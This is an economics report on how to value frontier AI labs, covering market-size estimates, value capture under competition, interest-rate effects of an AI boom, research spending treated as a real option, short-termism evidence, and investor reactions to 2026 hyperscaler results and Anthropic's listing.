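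Software budgets are the most cautious measure of the market, because customers already spend that money on something similar. But they are probably too low a ceiling, since a company that buys a coding agent may pay for it by hiring fewer programmers. World output, at the other extreme, limits customers' total spending but includes rent, food and many other things that AI companies won't sell.

The pay of workers is more useful if an analyst breaks it down:

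AI revenue = total pay × share of work AI can do × share of that work customers give to AI × price of AI as a share of the pay it replaces

If AI can do 30% of paid work, customers give it half of that work, and it costs a fifth as much as the workers, revenue is $60 trillion × 30% × 50% × 20%, or $1.8 trillion. That matches what the three labs need, but none of the three percentages is known. If each were a third lower, revenue would be about $0.5 trillion, and if each were one and a half times as high, about $6.1 trillion.

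Bankers working on SpaceX's public offering put the total market for xAI much higher, at $22 trillion, a figure Damodaran called "more hallucination than estimate." By the formula above, AI would have to do more than a third of all paid work, and charge as much as the people it replaced, to reach that figure.

The largest markets also come with the largest political risks. The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder* reports that Damodaran thinks the most optimistic valuations require AI to replace whole jobs, and that half of white-collar workers would lose theirs if it succeeded. Governments might then tax AI profits or make employers keep paying the people they laid off. If such measures halved the profit in the last outcome of the four-outcome example, the lab's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $0.92 trillion.

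### Value created and profit kept

A large market does not guarantee large profits. Suppose a company pays $100 for a task, and AI can do it equally well at a cost of $10. The AI creates $90 of value each time, but the price decides who gets it:

| | One lab | Two equal labs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $80 | $12 |
| Lab's profit | $70 | $2 |
| Customer's saving | $20 | $88 |
| Value created | $90 | $90 |

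Competition moves almost all the value to the customer. It also shrinks the market as investors measure it, from $80 of revenue per task to $12, although AI does the same amount of work. The customer may not keep the $88 either, because its own competitors can buy the same AI and cut their prices.

A lab with a better model can charge more than its competitor, but only by as much as customers value the improvement. If the competitor's model also costs $10 to run and customers value its work at $95 instead of $100, the better lab can charge up to about $15. Its profit depends on its $5 advantage over the competitor, and much less on its $90 advantage over a human worker. A forecast based on the pay that AI replaces can therefore greatly overestimate profit even if it correctly predicts how much work AI will do.

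Pástor and Veronesi also think that new technology benefits workers and consumers in the long run, rather than producers. In one version of their model, the productivity gains last but all go to labor after some years. Share prices still rise and then fall, though by less, all else equal. AI could be different if it replaces workers instead of making them more productive, but customers would still gain from competition between labs.

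AI companies could also make high profits without creating much value. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Pricing Transformative AI* that this could happen if AI replaced labor at only slightly lower cost. If AI did the $100 task for $95 and one lab controlled it, the lab could keep nearly all of the $5 saving. Across trillions of dollars of work, the lab would earn a great deal, but the economy as a whole would hardly grow. High prices for AI shares are therefore not good evidence that investors expect an economic boom.

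### How fast growth could raise interest rates

If AI did cause a boom, future profits might be worth less today. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, express this with a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

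r = ρ + g/σ

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how reluctant people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. At 2%, $100 due in ten years is worth $82 today, but at 31% it is worth less than $7. A danger of human extinction would also raise the rate, because people who may not be alive in ten years have less reason to save.

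For shares, faster growth also raises profits, so the overall effect depends on σ. The terminal value formula shows this for a company that pays out all its profits and grows as fast as the economy forever. With ρ at 3%, investors would pay the following for each dollar of next year's profit:

| σ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Price | Interest rate at 10% growth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | $20 | 23% | $7.70 |
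| 1 | 5% | $33 | 13% | $33 |
| 1.25 | 4.6% | $38 | 11% | $100 |

Faster growth lowers share prices if σ is below 1 and raises them if σ is above 1. The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reverses this condition in one sentence, but its example, in which σ is 0.1, correctly has prices falling. Economists disagree about the value of σ, so theory alone can't determine whether a boom would raise the average share price.

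An AI lab's profits might grow much faster than the economy, unlike an average company's, but they would need to. If interest rates rose from 5% to 13%, a lab would have to earn about 2.1 times as much in year ten, and 4.3 times as much in year twenty, for those profits to be worth the same today. In the four-outcome example, if an analyst calculated the $20 trillion using ordinary interest rates and the cash arrived in about ten years, the higher rate would cut that figure to $9.6 trillion and the lab's total value to $0.90 trillion.

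Interest rates may rise by less, or even fall, for several reasons. Uncertainty about growth makes people save more in case things go badly. With σ at 0.5, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by 2 points. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI may improve goods as well as make more of them. If a dollar will buy something far better in ten years, perhaps a cure for a disease, people may want to save more. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect. They also accept that people who care mainly about how they compare with others would not save less when everyone gets richer.

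Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Decker. In its model, households that are wealthier when advanced AI arrives control more of the automated labor. Even under moderate versions of this assumption, interest rates rise substantially before the AI exists.

### What bond prices reveal

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low long-term interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. By March 2026, the 30-year real rate in the US was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin still thought this was far too low for investors to be expecting economic growth of 30% a year, and that borrowing to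 build data centers had probably caused part of the increase. He said growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates.

However, the bond market is a weak test of unlikely outcomes. Suppose growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and that in an AI boom growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 30%. If investors were certain of the boom, the Ramsey rule would give a 30-year rate of about 12%. If they thought it had a 50% chance, the rate would be about 5.1%. At 5%, it would be only about 3.2%, because there would still be a 95% chance that the bond is worth its usual amount. A rate of 2.75% therefore suggests that investors don't think a boom is likely, but they could still give it the 5% chance that provided most of the lab's value in the four-outcome example.

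*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compares US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were followed by forecasters on the website Metaculus expecting general AI sooner. In a simple version of the theory, the falls mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

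This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument would predict if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. The statistical evidence is weakened, though, because many of the thirty 30-day periods overlap. Together they add up to 900 trading days, more than there were between the first release and the last. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate them and get similar results when they leave out up to three releases, but other economic news is hard to rule out completely. The effect on share prices would also be small. Lowering a 10% discount rate by 0.1 percentage points makes cash due in 20 years worth about 2% more.

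Andrews and Farboodi describe several explanations from 2026 that don't require investors to expect slower growth. AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares, so that buyers of safe bonds expect to be poorer. The gains may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or good news about AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. A separate study by Björkegren found that rates fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones. That might mean investors expect the gains to spread more widely when the technology does, though the result isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

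If AI makes some people poorer, shares in AI companies could also serve as insurance. A programmer who might lose a $150,000 salary to AI could buy shares in a lab that would profit from the same event. The programmer might reasonably pay more for those shares than the expected profits justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, by contrast, investors want a discount on a technology that affects everyone, because it makes them all richer or poorer together.

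## Treating research spending as an option

A small chance of an enormous payoff can account for most of a lab's value, but the lab does not have to fund all the research at once. It can run a cheap experiment and invest more only if the result is good. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest more after learning more. Research that looks like a bad investment on its own can be worthwhile if it gives the company such an option.

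### A small project that leads to a large one

In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976), Myers divided a company's value into the value of what it already has and the value of its opportunities to invest later, which it can turn down. In the published version (1977), he called these opportunities "real options" and compared them to call options, which give an investor the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

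Suppose a pilot costs $10 and the full project costs another $100. The project has a 30% chance of being worth $200 and a 70% chance of being worth only $20, and the pilot shows which it will be. Leaving out discounting, the company's profit is:

| | Success (30%) | Failure (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to everything now | $90 | −$90 | −$36 |
| Decide after the pilot | $90 | −$10 | $20 |

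The right to stop adds $56 of expected value, because it gives the company a 70% chance of avoiding an $80 loss. A company that can decide after the pilot needs only a 10% chance of success to justify starting, compared with more than 50% if it had to commit to everything now. If the chance is above 87.5%, the company should skip the pilot and build the project, because the pilot would rarely lead it to stop.

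The result depends on how well the pilot predicts the full project. If the pilot is right 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, the average profit falls from $20 to $2.80. Below about 77% accuracy, the pilot isn't worth its cost. A lab faces the same problem when it tests a training method on a small model, since what helps a small model may not help a large one.

### What a lab can stop

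Unlike the pilot in the example, the small experiments before a large training run can together cost more than the run itself. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If experiments cost $90 and the final run costs $10, canceling the final run saves only $10 of the $100 total. A lab might avoid larger investments in the next round of research and in the data centers that will serve customers.

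Labs often have to order those data centers before they have the research results. Suppose the company in the example must sign for part of the $100 project before the pilot ends, and can't get that money back:

| Amount owed before the result | Profit if the pilot fails | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$10 | $20 |
| $20 | −$30 | $6 |
| $40 | −$50 | −$8 |
| $60 | −$70 | −$22 |
| $80 or more | −$90 | −$36 |

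The pilot stops being worthwhile once the company owes more than about $29 in advance. At $80, the company might as well have committed to everything. Contracts with minimum payments, like Anthropic's with Google and Amazon, therefore take away much of the flexibility that experiments provide.

A lab can recover some of the money it has committed to chips if they have another use. If the company owes $60 but can earn $45 by using the chips to serve customers, its average profit rises from −$22 to $9.50. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, far less than it spent on computing power for research, so it could move a lot of capacity to customers. SpaceX has made a similar switch,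 moving its own training to a newer data center and renting the older one, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, mostly for inference (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*).

Anthropic has also paid for the ability to switch suppliers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But Anthropic warns that its leased or dedicated infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs. Moving chips from research to serving customers also helps only if customers want more. If research fails because the whole industry has stopped making progress, cheaper competitors will catch up and the spare capacity may earn little.

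Leases that end early are another source of flexibility, but it matters who can end them. Suppose a lab rents chips for $100, and the market rent for the same chips is equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $50. Compared with renting at the market price, the lease gains or loses the lab:

| Who can end the lease | Rent rises to $150 | Rent falls to $50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50 | −$50 | $0 |
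| Only the lab | $50 | $0 | $25 |
| Only the supplier | $0 | −$50 | −$25 |
| Either side | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Anthropic's leases with SpaceX are of the last kind, and according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, either company could have left by early November. Under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, the earliest exit is early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other. The later dates give Anthropic less freedom to leave but a few more months of certain supply.

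Debt can also keep a company from using an option it still has. Suppose a company has no other assets, owes lenders $30, and finds a project that costs $100 and is worth $120. If shareholders put up the $100, the lenders collect their $30 first and the shareholders keep only $90, so they will refuse, even though the project is worth $20 more than it costs. This was Myers' main point, and it explains why companies with valuable growth opportunities should be careful about borrowing. A struggling lab's large unpaid bills to cloud companies could discourage new investors in the same way.

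### Why waiting has value

A company can also wait without running a pilot. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The discount rate is 10%.

If the company builds now, its widgets are worth $1,100 on average, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50% chance of making $850, and that chance is worth $386 today. Waiting is better by $86, even though the company gives up a year of sales. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than $642.

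The usual rule, to invest whenever the present value exceeds the cost, would accept any cost below $1,100. The rule fails here because it compares building now with never building. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed this argument into a general theory of investment. The gap between value and cost needed to justify investing can be even larger than in the factory example. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until a project is worth twice its cost.

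Waiting helps only if the company will learn something in the meantime. In a paper on projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck separates uncertainty about input prices, which change even if the company doesn't invest, from technical uncertainty, which the company can resolve only by doing the work. A lab can learn next year's chip prices by waiting, but it may have to run an experiment to find out whether a training method works, unless a competitor will run the experiment and publish the result. In the first example, a company that learned the pilot's result for free would make $30 on average instead of $20.

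*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies that buy AI. A customer can install a system now, run a pilot or wait, and the pilot beats waiting only if what the customer learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can lead customers to postpone full installation, because a system built around today's models may capture only part of later improvements. A lab that tells investors its next model will be far better may therefore also give some customers a reason to wait.

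### How rivals change the timing

In Pindyck's example, nobody else can build the factory. If a competitor had more than about a 22% chance of taking the whole market during the year of waiting, the value of waiting would fall from $386 to less than the $300 from building now, and the company should build immediately.

Competitors who watch each other can lose nearly all the value of waiting. Suppose only the first company to start a project earns anything from it, and the profit depends on when it starts:

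| Year the project starts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of profit | −$10 | $5 | $20 | $30 | $35 |

A company with no competitors would wait until year 5. If two companies compete, each would rather start in year 4 and earn $30 than let the other win in year 5. The same reasoning applies to year 4 and then to year 3, so one of them starts in year 2 and earns $5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) traces models that combine options with such races to papers by Grenadier, Weeds, and Huisman and Kort from 2002 and 2003.

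Rivalry doesn't always make companies hurry. Weeds found that when a technology is uncertain enough, both companies may delay. The company that builds second may also keep much of its profit. If a competitor were certain to build first but this reduced the waiting company's expected profit by only a fifth, waiting would be worth $309, slightly more than the $300 from building now. AI models lose their lead within months, and followers can copy much of what worked, so a lab that starts a research project second probably hasn't lost the whole market.

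The argument for hurrying is stronger for data centers, at least while customers are short of capacity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares connecting a data center to the grid with powering it from its own gas generators or from solar panels and batteries. It finds that getting the chips running sooner matters more than differences in the cost of energy. Based on OpenAI's figures for 2025, which work out to about $10.5 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data center would bring in about $88 million a month, while paying an extra $50 per megawatt-hour for electricity would cost less than $4 million a month. A delay would cost much less if the data center would have stood half empty.

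Power companies have more reason to wait. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models data centers and new power plants as uncertain processes and finds that rapid growth in demand may not bring enough investment in electricity. Demand forecasts may be wrong, projects may fail, and if too many plants open, the price of power falls for all of them. A lab that wants to expand quickly may therefore have to wait for its electricity supplier.

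Tan's own model adds the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. Suppose the first company to deploy it wins $50, and deployment by either company has a 10% chance of costing each of them $1,000. The first company expects to lose $50, and the second expects to lose $100. Being first is therefore $50 better than being second, and it still would be if the catastrophe cost each company $1 million, because both bear the loss regardless of which one deploys. Each may therefore deploy even though both would be better off if neither did.

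This result assumes that someone will deploy anyway and that the danger is the same whoever does. If the first company could cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% by waiting, it would save $50, which would cancel out the prize. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models two companies choosing how fast to advance. In their model, the companies keep racing when the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules racing out. Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies have more trouble slowing down together when they can hide what their models can do.

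### When an option claim can be tested

Executives can use the language of options to defend almost any spending. The $10 pilot in the example needs a 10% chance of success if the project is worth $200. If an executive says the project could be worth $10,100, a 0.1% chance is enough. Nobody outside the company can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and the executive may not be able to either. Myers pointed out that the value of most corporate investments is "not objectively observable" and that managers estimate it themselves. He worried about managers who understate it to avoid investing, but managers who want to invest can just as easily overstate it.

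Managers may also fail to stop. If the company went ahead with half of the projects whose pilots failed, its average profit would fall from $20 to −$8. To make any money, it has to cancel at least 64% of them. Or it might respond to each failure with another $10 pilot because the next one could succeed. After ten failures, it would have spent as much as the full project costs. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal, who argued in a 2004 paper that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the company has a credible right to invest, a limited loss and a meaningful choice later.

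Investors can check a company's claim that a research project is an option if the company is able to stop the project and names both a decision date and a measurable result that would make it stop. The date has to come before the company commits most of the money. For example, the company might say that it will not order the chips for a large training run unless a small model reaches a certain score by June 30.

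Google's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX meets all three conditions. If SpaceX missed its September 2026 delivery date and a month's grace period, Google could cancel or take fewer chips at a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That clause protects Google against late delivery but not against disappointing demand for AI. Anthropic's SpaceX leases have dates and allow it to leave, but Anthropic has not said what result would make it do so. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would pause building in the worst case, but he specified neither a date nor a result.

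Probabilities also become easier to check over many projects. If a company gives each of its pilots a 30% chance of success, it should stop after about seven in ten of them. Suppose it runs ten unrelated pilots and goes ahead with all ten projects. If the 30% was right and the company stopped after every failure, this would happen about six times in a million. Either the company was too pessimistic about its pilots, which is unlikely when it was asking for money, or it is not stopping when they fail.

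A lab that doesn't want competitors to see its targets could give them to its directors or an outside auditor before the work starts, and publish only how many projects met their targets and how many it stopped. Managers could still choose targets that are too easy, but investors would have a record to compare with the company's later results.

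## How stock markets judge long-horizon research spending

Managers who care about the share price may do too little research if investors undervalue it, and too much if investors overvalue it. Economists have looked for this mispricing by following the shares of research-heavy companies, asking managers what they do under pressure, and comparing listed companies with private ones.

### Returns to research-heavy companies

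If investors undervalued research, shares in companies that do a lot of it would start out too cheap and later earn unusually high returns. Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis (2001), in *The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures*, tested this on listed US companies from 1975 to 1995. They sorted the companies by research spending each year and followed their shares for three years. Companies that did research returned an average of 19.65% a year, compared with 19.50% for those that did none. Investors seem to have priced research about right on average, even though companies had to deduct it from profit immediately.

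In contrast, shares in the fifth of companies that spent the most on research relative to their market value returned about 6% a year more than similar shares. If that extra return came from investors correcting a mistake over three years, the shares were initially about 16% underpriced. Many of these shares had performed badly beforehand, so investors may have given up on research that still had value. But shares in research-heavy companies were also more volatile, so part of the extra return could be a reward for risk.

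Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique (2004) studied 8,313 unexpectedly large increases in companies' research spending between 1951 and 2001. The companies' shares did better than expected over the next five years, which suggests that investors were slow to recognize the research's value. Neither this study nor the 2001 one gives much reason to think that Anthropic is undervalued. The underpriced companies in the 2001 study were mostly ones investors had lost interest in, while Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November 2026.

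### Pressure to meet earnings targets

Even if share prices are right on average, managers may cut research to avoid one bad quarter. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed about twenty more. About 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, if their company was about to miss an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project to meet the target, even at a small loss of company value, and 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

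The survey doesn't measure how much value companies lose this way, and people don't always act as they say they would, though there is some evidence that they do in this case. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that research spending grows more slowly at companies that just meet analysts' profit forecasts than at those that just miss them, as one would expect if some companies cut research to meet the forecasts.

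Accounting rules affect which spending is most likely to be cut. Cutting a dollar of researchers' pay or rented research compute raises this quarter's profit by a dollar. Cutting a dollar of chips with a six-year life raises it by only about four cents. A manager who needs to meet a profit target would therefore cut research long before data centers. This may help explain why the hyperscalers kept buying chips as their free cash flow disappeared. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, as saying that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]."

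### Listed and private companies

Private companies have no share price to protect, so they are a useful comparison for public ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched public and private US companies by size and industry and followed them from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year, compared with about 4% for the public ones. They also responded more strongly when their investment opportunities improved. The differences were greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, where pressure from investors should matter most.

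However, the data on private companies did not show research separately, so the study is mainly about assets such as buildings and equipment. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns, which do show research separately, and reached the opposite conclusion. In those returns, public companies invest more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Companies also shift investment toward research after they go public, and away from it if they return to private ownership.

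Going public may still change the kind of research a company does. Comparing a company before and after its listing doesn't measure this well, because companies often list just after a success they could not have repeated anyway. To avoid this problem, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studies about 1,800 US companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, including about 320 that later withdrew. A company is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after it files. That fall should not otherwise affect how original the company's patents are years later, so it works somewhat like a lottery that decides which companies list.

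Bernstein found that going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40% over the next five years, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not fall. Some of the best inventors left, those who stayed did less original work, and the companies bought more technology from outside. This is compatible with the tax data, since a listed company can spend more on research and still produce less original work. Anthropic may face the same problem once its researchers can sell their shares, because they will have less financial reason to stay.

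### Investors who pay for losses

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan notes that critics have been calling American companies short-sighted since around 1980. He argues that if the critics had been right, profits would have suffered in the following decades, but profits rose to near record levels. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies that other investors supposedly neglect, should also have earned exceptional returns. They did in the 1990s but mostly haven't since.

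Stock market investors have often paid high prices for companies with no profits. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who tracks US public offerings, found that about four in five companies that went public in 2000 were losing money. Most of those investors did badly, so their patience was misplaced. In 2026, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion just after a quarter with an operating loss. Investors who pay that much may be too optimistic, but they are willing to wait for profits.

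In these studies, investors seem to value research roughly correctly on average, though with large errors in both directions. Managers of listed companies feel pressure to meet quarterly targets and sometimes give in to it.

### How investors reacted to hyperscaler results in 2026

The hyperscalers' results show how investors react when AI spending uses up a company's cash. Most of the money goes to data centers that serve customers as well as researchers, so the reactions are only indirect evidence of how investors value research.

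In July, three of the four companies reported the following for April to June. The cash flow figures come from 凤凰网, and the Alphabet price move comes from FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, a service that summarizes earnings reports.

| July 2026 | Free cash flow in the quarter | Forecast capital expenditure | Share price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −$5.9 billion | $195–205 billion for 2026, up from $180–190 billion | −6.9% |
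| Meta | $0.8 billion | $130–145 billion for 2026, unchanged | −8% to −10% after hours |
| Microsoft | $19.6 billion | about $50 billion for July to September | +4% after hours |

Amazon raised its plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion the same month. In October, all four companies reported on July to September:

| October 2026 | Free cash flow | Forecast capital expenditure | Share price move |
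|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | up to $205 billion for 2026 | −12.6% the next day |
| Amazon | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | about $220 billion for 2026, unchanged | −7% after hours |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion in the quarter | $135–145 billion for 2026 | +5% at first, later −10% |
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion in the quarter | over $50 billion for October to December | −1.6% on the second day |

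Amazon's own release (2026) gives the same cash flow figure, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. The Meta figures come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and those for revenue and operating profit match Meta's release (2026).

Alphabet's two reports don't fit well with the pattern the tables seem to show, in which investors punish companies that run out of cash and spare the one that doesn't. In July, Alphabet added $15 billion to its spending plans, and its shares fell about 7%. In October, Alphabet left the top of its forecast unchanged, and its shares fell almost twice as far. The $9.1 billion outflow was less than 2% of the roughly $500 billion that shareholders lost in a day, according to *Google Parent Alphabet Loses About $500 Billion in a Day* (Mones, 2026).

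The October report had other bad news. Growth in revenue from Google Search and related products, about half of Alphabet's total, slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). Clicks on Google's ads rose 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Total revenue and adjusted earnings per share both missed forecasts (凤凰网, *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报*, 2026).

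A small cut in expected growth could explain the whole fall, even if investors had not changed their minds about AI spending. At a 10% discount rate, the terminal value formula values a company growing 5% a year at 20 times next year's profit. Lowering the growth forecast to 4.3% reduces that to 17.5 times, a 12% drop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, reported that Bank of America valued Google's search business at about 10 times earnings, which in the same formula implies no future growth.

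AI spending and the search slowdown are also connected. Google's AI answers lead people to click on fewer links, so Alphabet is paying for a technology that may hurt its most profitable business. But if Google had not built it, those people might have gone to ChatGPT instead. So an investor who sold because of the slowdown could be worried about AI without thinking Alphabet is spending too much on it.

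The other reports were just as mixed. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years, but its total sales and its outlook for the holiday quarter were below forecasts (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Part of that weakness came from holding its Prime Day sale in the second quarter instead of the third in most large countries. Amazon says sales would otherwise have grown about 16% instead of 12%. Its managers also said spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Meta reported higher revenue than analysts expected, but also a $9.9 billion legal charge and plans for a new class of shares.

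Microsoft spent $45.2 billion including leases, less than forecast. It blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late, the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026) reported. Shares in smaller companies that rent out AI computing fell on the news. An analyst who counted the lower spending as restraint would be mistaking a construction delay for a decision to cut back.

### What an event study can separate

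Researchers use event studies to separate a company's own news from movements in the whole market. They first look at several months of ordinary trading and estimate how the share price usually moves with the market. They then calculate how much of the move on the day of the news was unusual:

Abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, b measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and a is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. If b is 1.2, a is zero and the market falls 1%, the share should fall 1.2%. If it actually falls 6.9%, its abnormal return is −5.7%. FN2 gives the same fall and abnormal return for Alphabet in July, so the market accounted for about a sixth of the fall.

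Adjusting for the market's return would not make Alphabet's October fall any smaller. On Alphabet's worst day, four out of five companies in the S&P 500 index rose, and the index would have risen too without Alphabet (Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026)). An analyst who subtracts the return on the whole index also subtracts part of Alphabet's own fall, so it would be better to use an index that excludes Alphabet. The adjustment matters more for Microsoft. Its shares fell 1.6% on October 30, but the Nasdaq fell 2.9% the same day, so Microsoft did better than the market.

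The result also depends on how long the analyst watches the price. Euronews published *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) before US markets opened on the morning after Meta's report, but the shares later fell 10%. Investors would seem to have liked the report if the analyst used a very short window, but to have disliked it over a longer one. A longer window gives investors time to read the details, but it also exposes the price to more unrelated news.

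An event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of company news that arrive in the same report. To do that, researchers need many reports, so they can compare cases where spending was a surprise with cases where revenue was. Suppose shares typically move 6% after results for reasons unrelated to capital expenditure, and a spending surprise moves them 1%. Researchers would need about 144 reports to detect that effect reliably. The four hyperscalers publish a total of 16 a year, so collecting that many would take nine years.

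The researcher would also have to choose the right measure of surprise. Alphabet's earnings per share in July were more than three times what analysts expected, but the company had booked about $99 billion of gains on stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and others. A researcher who treated those earnings as good news about Alphabet's business would find the fall in its share price more puzzling than it was.

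*Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value* (Chan, Martin and Kensinger, 1990) is an event study of 95 announcements of higher research spending. The companies' shares rose by an average of 1.4% more than expected over two days, even when profits were falling. High-technology companies gained, while low-technology companies lost. McConnell and Muscarella (1985) found that industrial companies also gained, on average, when they announced more capital expenditure. So investors have often welcomed such spending when they thought the company had good projects to fund.

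The shares may do worse later, though. Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, found that when companies sharply increased capital expenditure, their shares went on to return about 2% a year less than those of comparable companies. One explanation is that investors are slow to notice when managers build too much. If so, a rise in the share price on the day a company announces its plans should not reassure them.

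Among the recent cases, Alphabet's July report comes closest to isolating the market's reaction to spending. Revenue beat forecasts by 2.2%, and the main bad news was higher spending and negative free cash flow (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). If Alphabet was then worth about $4 trillion, as it was just before the October fall, an abnormal return of −5.7% erased about $230 billion, far more than the extra $15 billion of spending. Even if Alphabet wasted an extra $15 billion every year forever, the present value of the loss would be only $150 billion at a 10% discount rate. Investors must have expected spending to keep rising, or reacted to something else.

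### Anthropic's first days of trading

Anthropic gives investors a more direct way to bet on research because it has no search engine or online store. Its shares closed their first day 17% above the $83 offering price but 13% below their opening price, according to BNN Bloomberg. That puts the opening price at about $112. Before the market opened the next morning, the shares were 10% above the offering price and 18% below the first day's opening price.

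A 17% first-day gain is close to the average for US offerings since 1980, which is about 19% according to Ritter's records. Companies and their banks usually set the price a little low so that the offering sells out. At the first day's close, the 980 million shares in the original offering were worth about $14 billion more than investors had paid. Anthropic could have raised most of that money for research if it had sold the shares at the higher price.

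The fall from the opening price is also weak evidence about Anthropic's research, because Wall Street's main indexes fell sharply that Thursday too. An event study can't adjust for this in the usual way, because a newly listed share has no trading history from which to estimate b. An analyst could estimate b from similar companies instead, but there aren't many.

The price also reflects the views of a small group of buyers. The shares sold to the public make up about 6% of Anthropic's fully diluted total. When opinions differ widely and few shares are available, the most optimistic investors can buy them all. Pessimists who own no shares would have to borrow some to sell, which is risky and often expensive soon after an offering. As employees and early investors become free to sell, the price could fall even if nobody changes their mind about the company.

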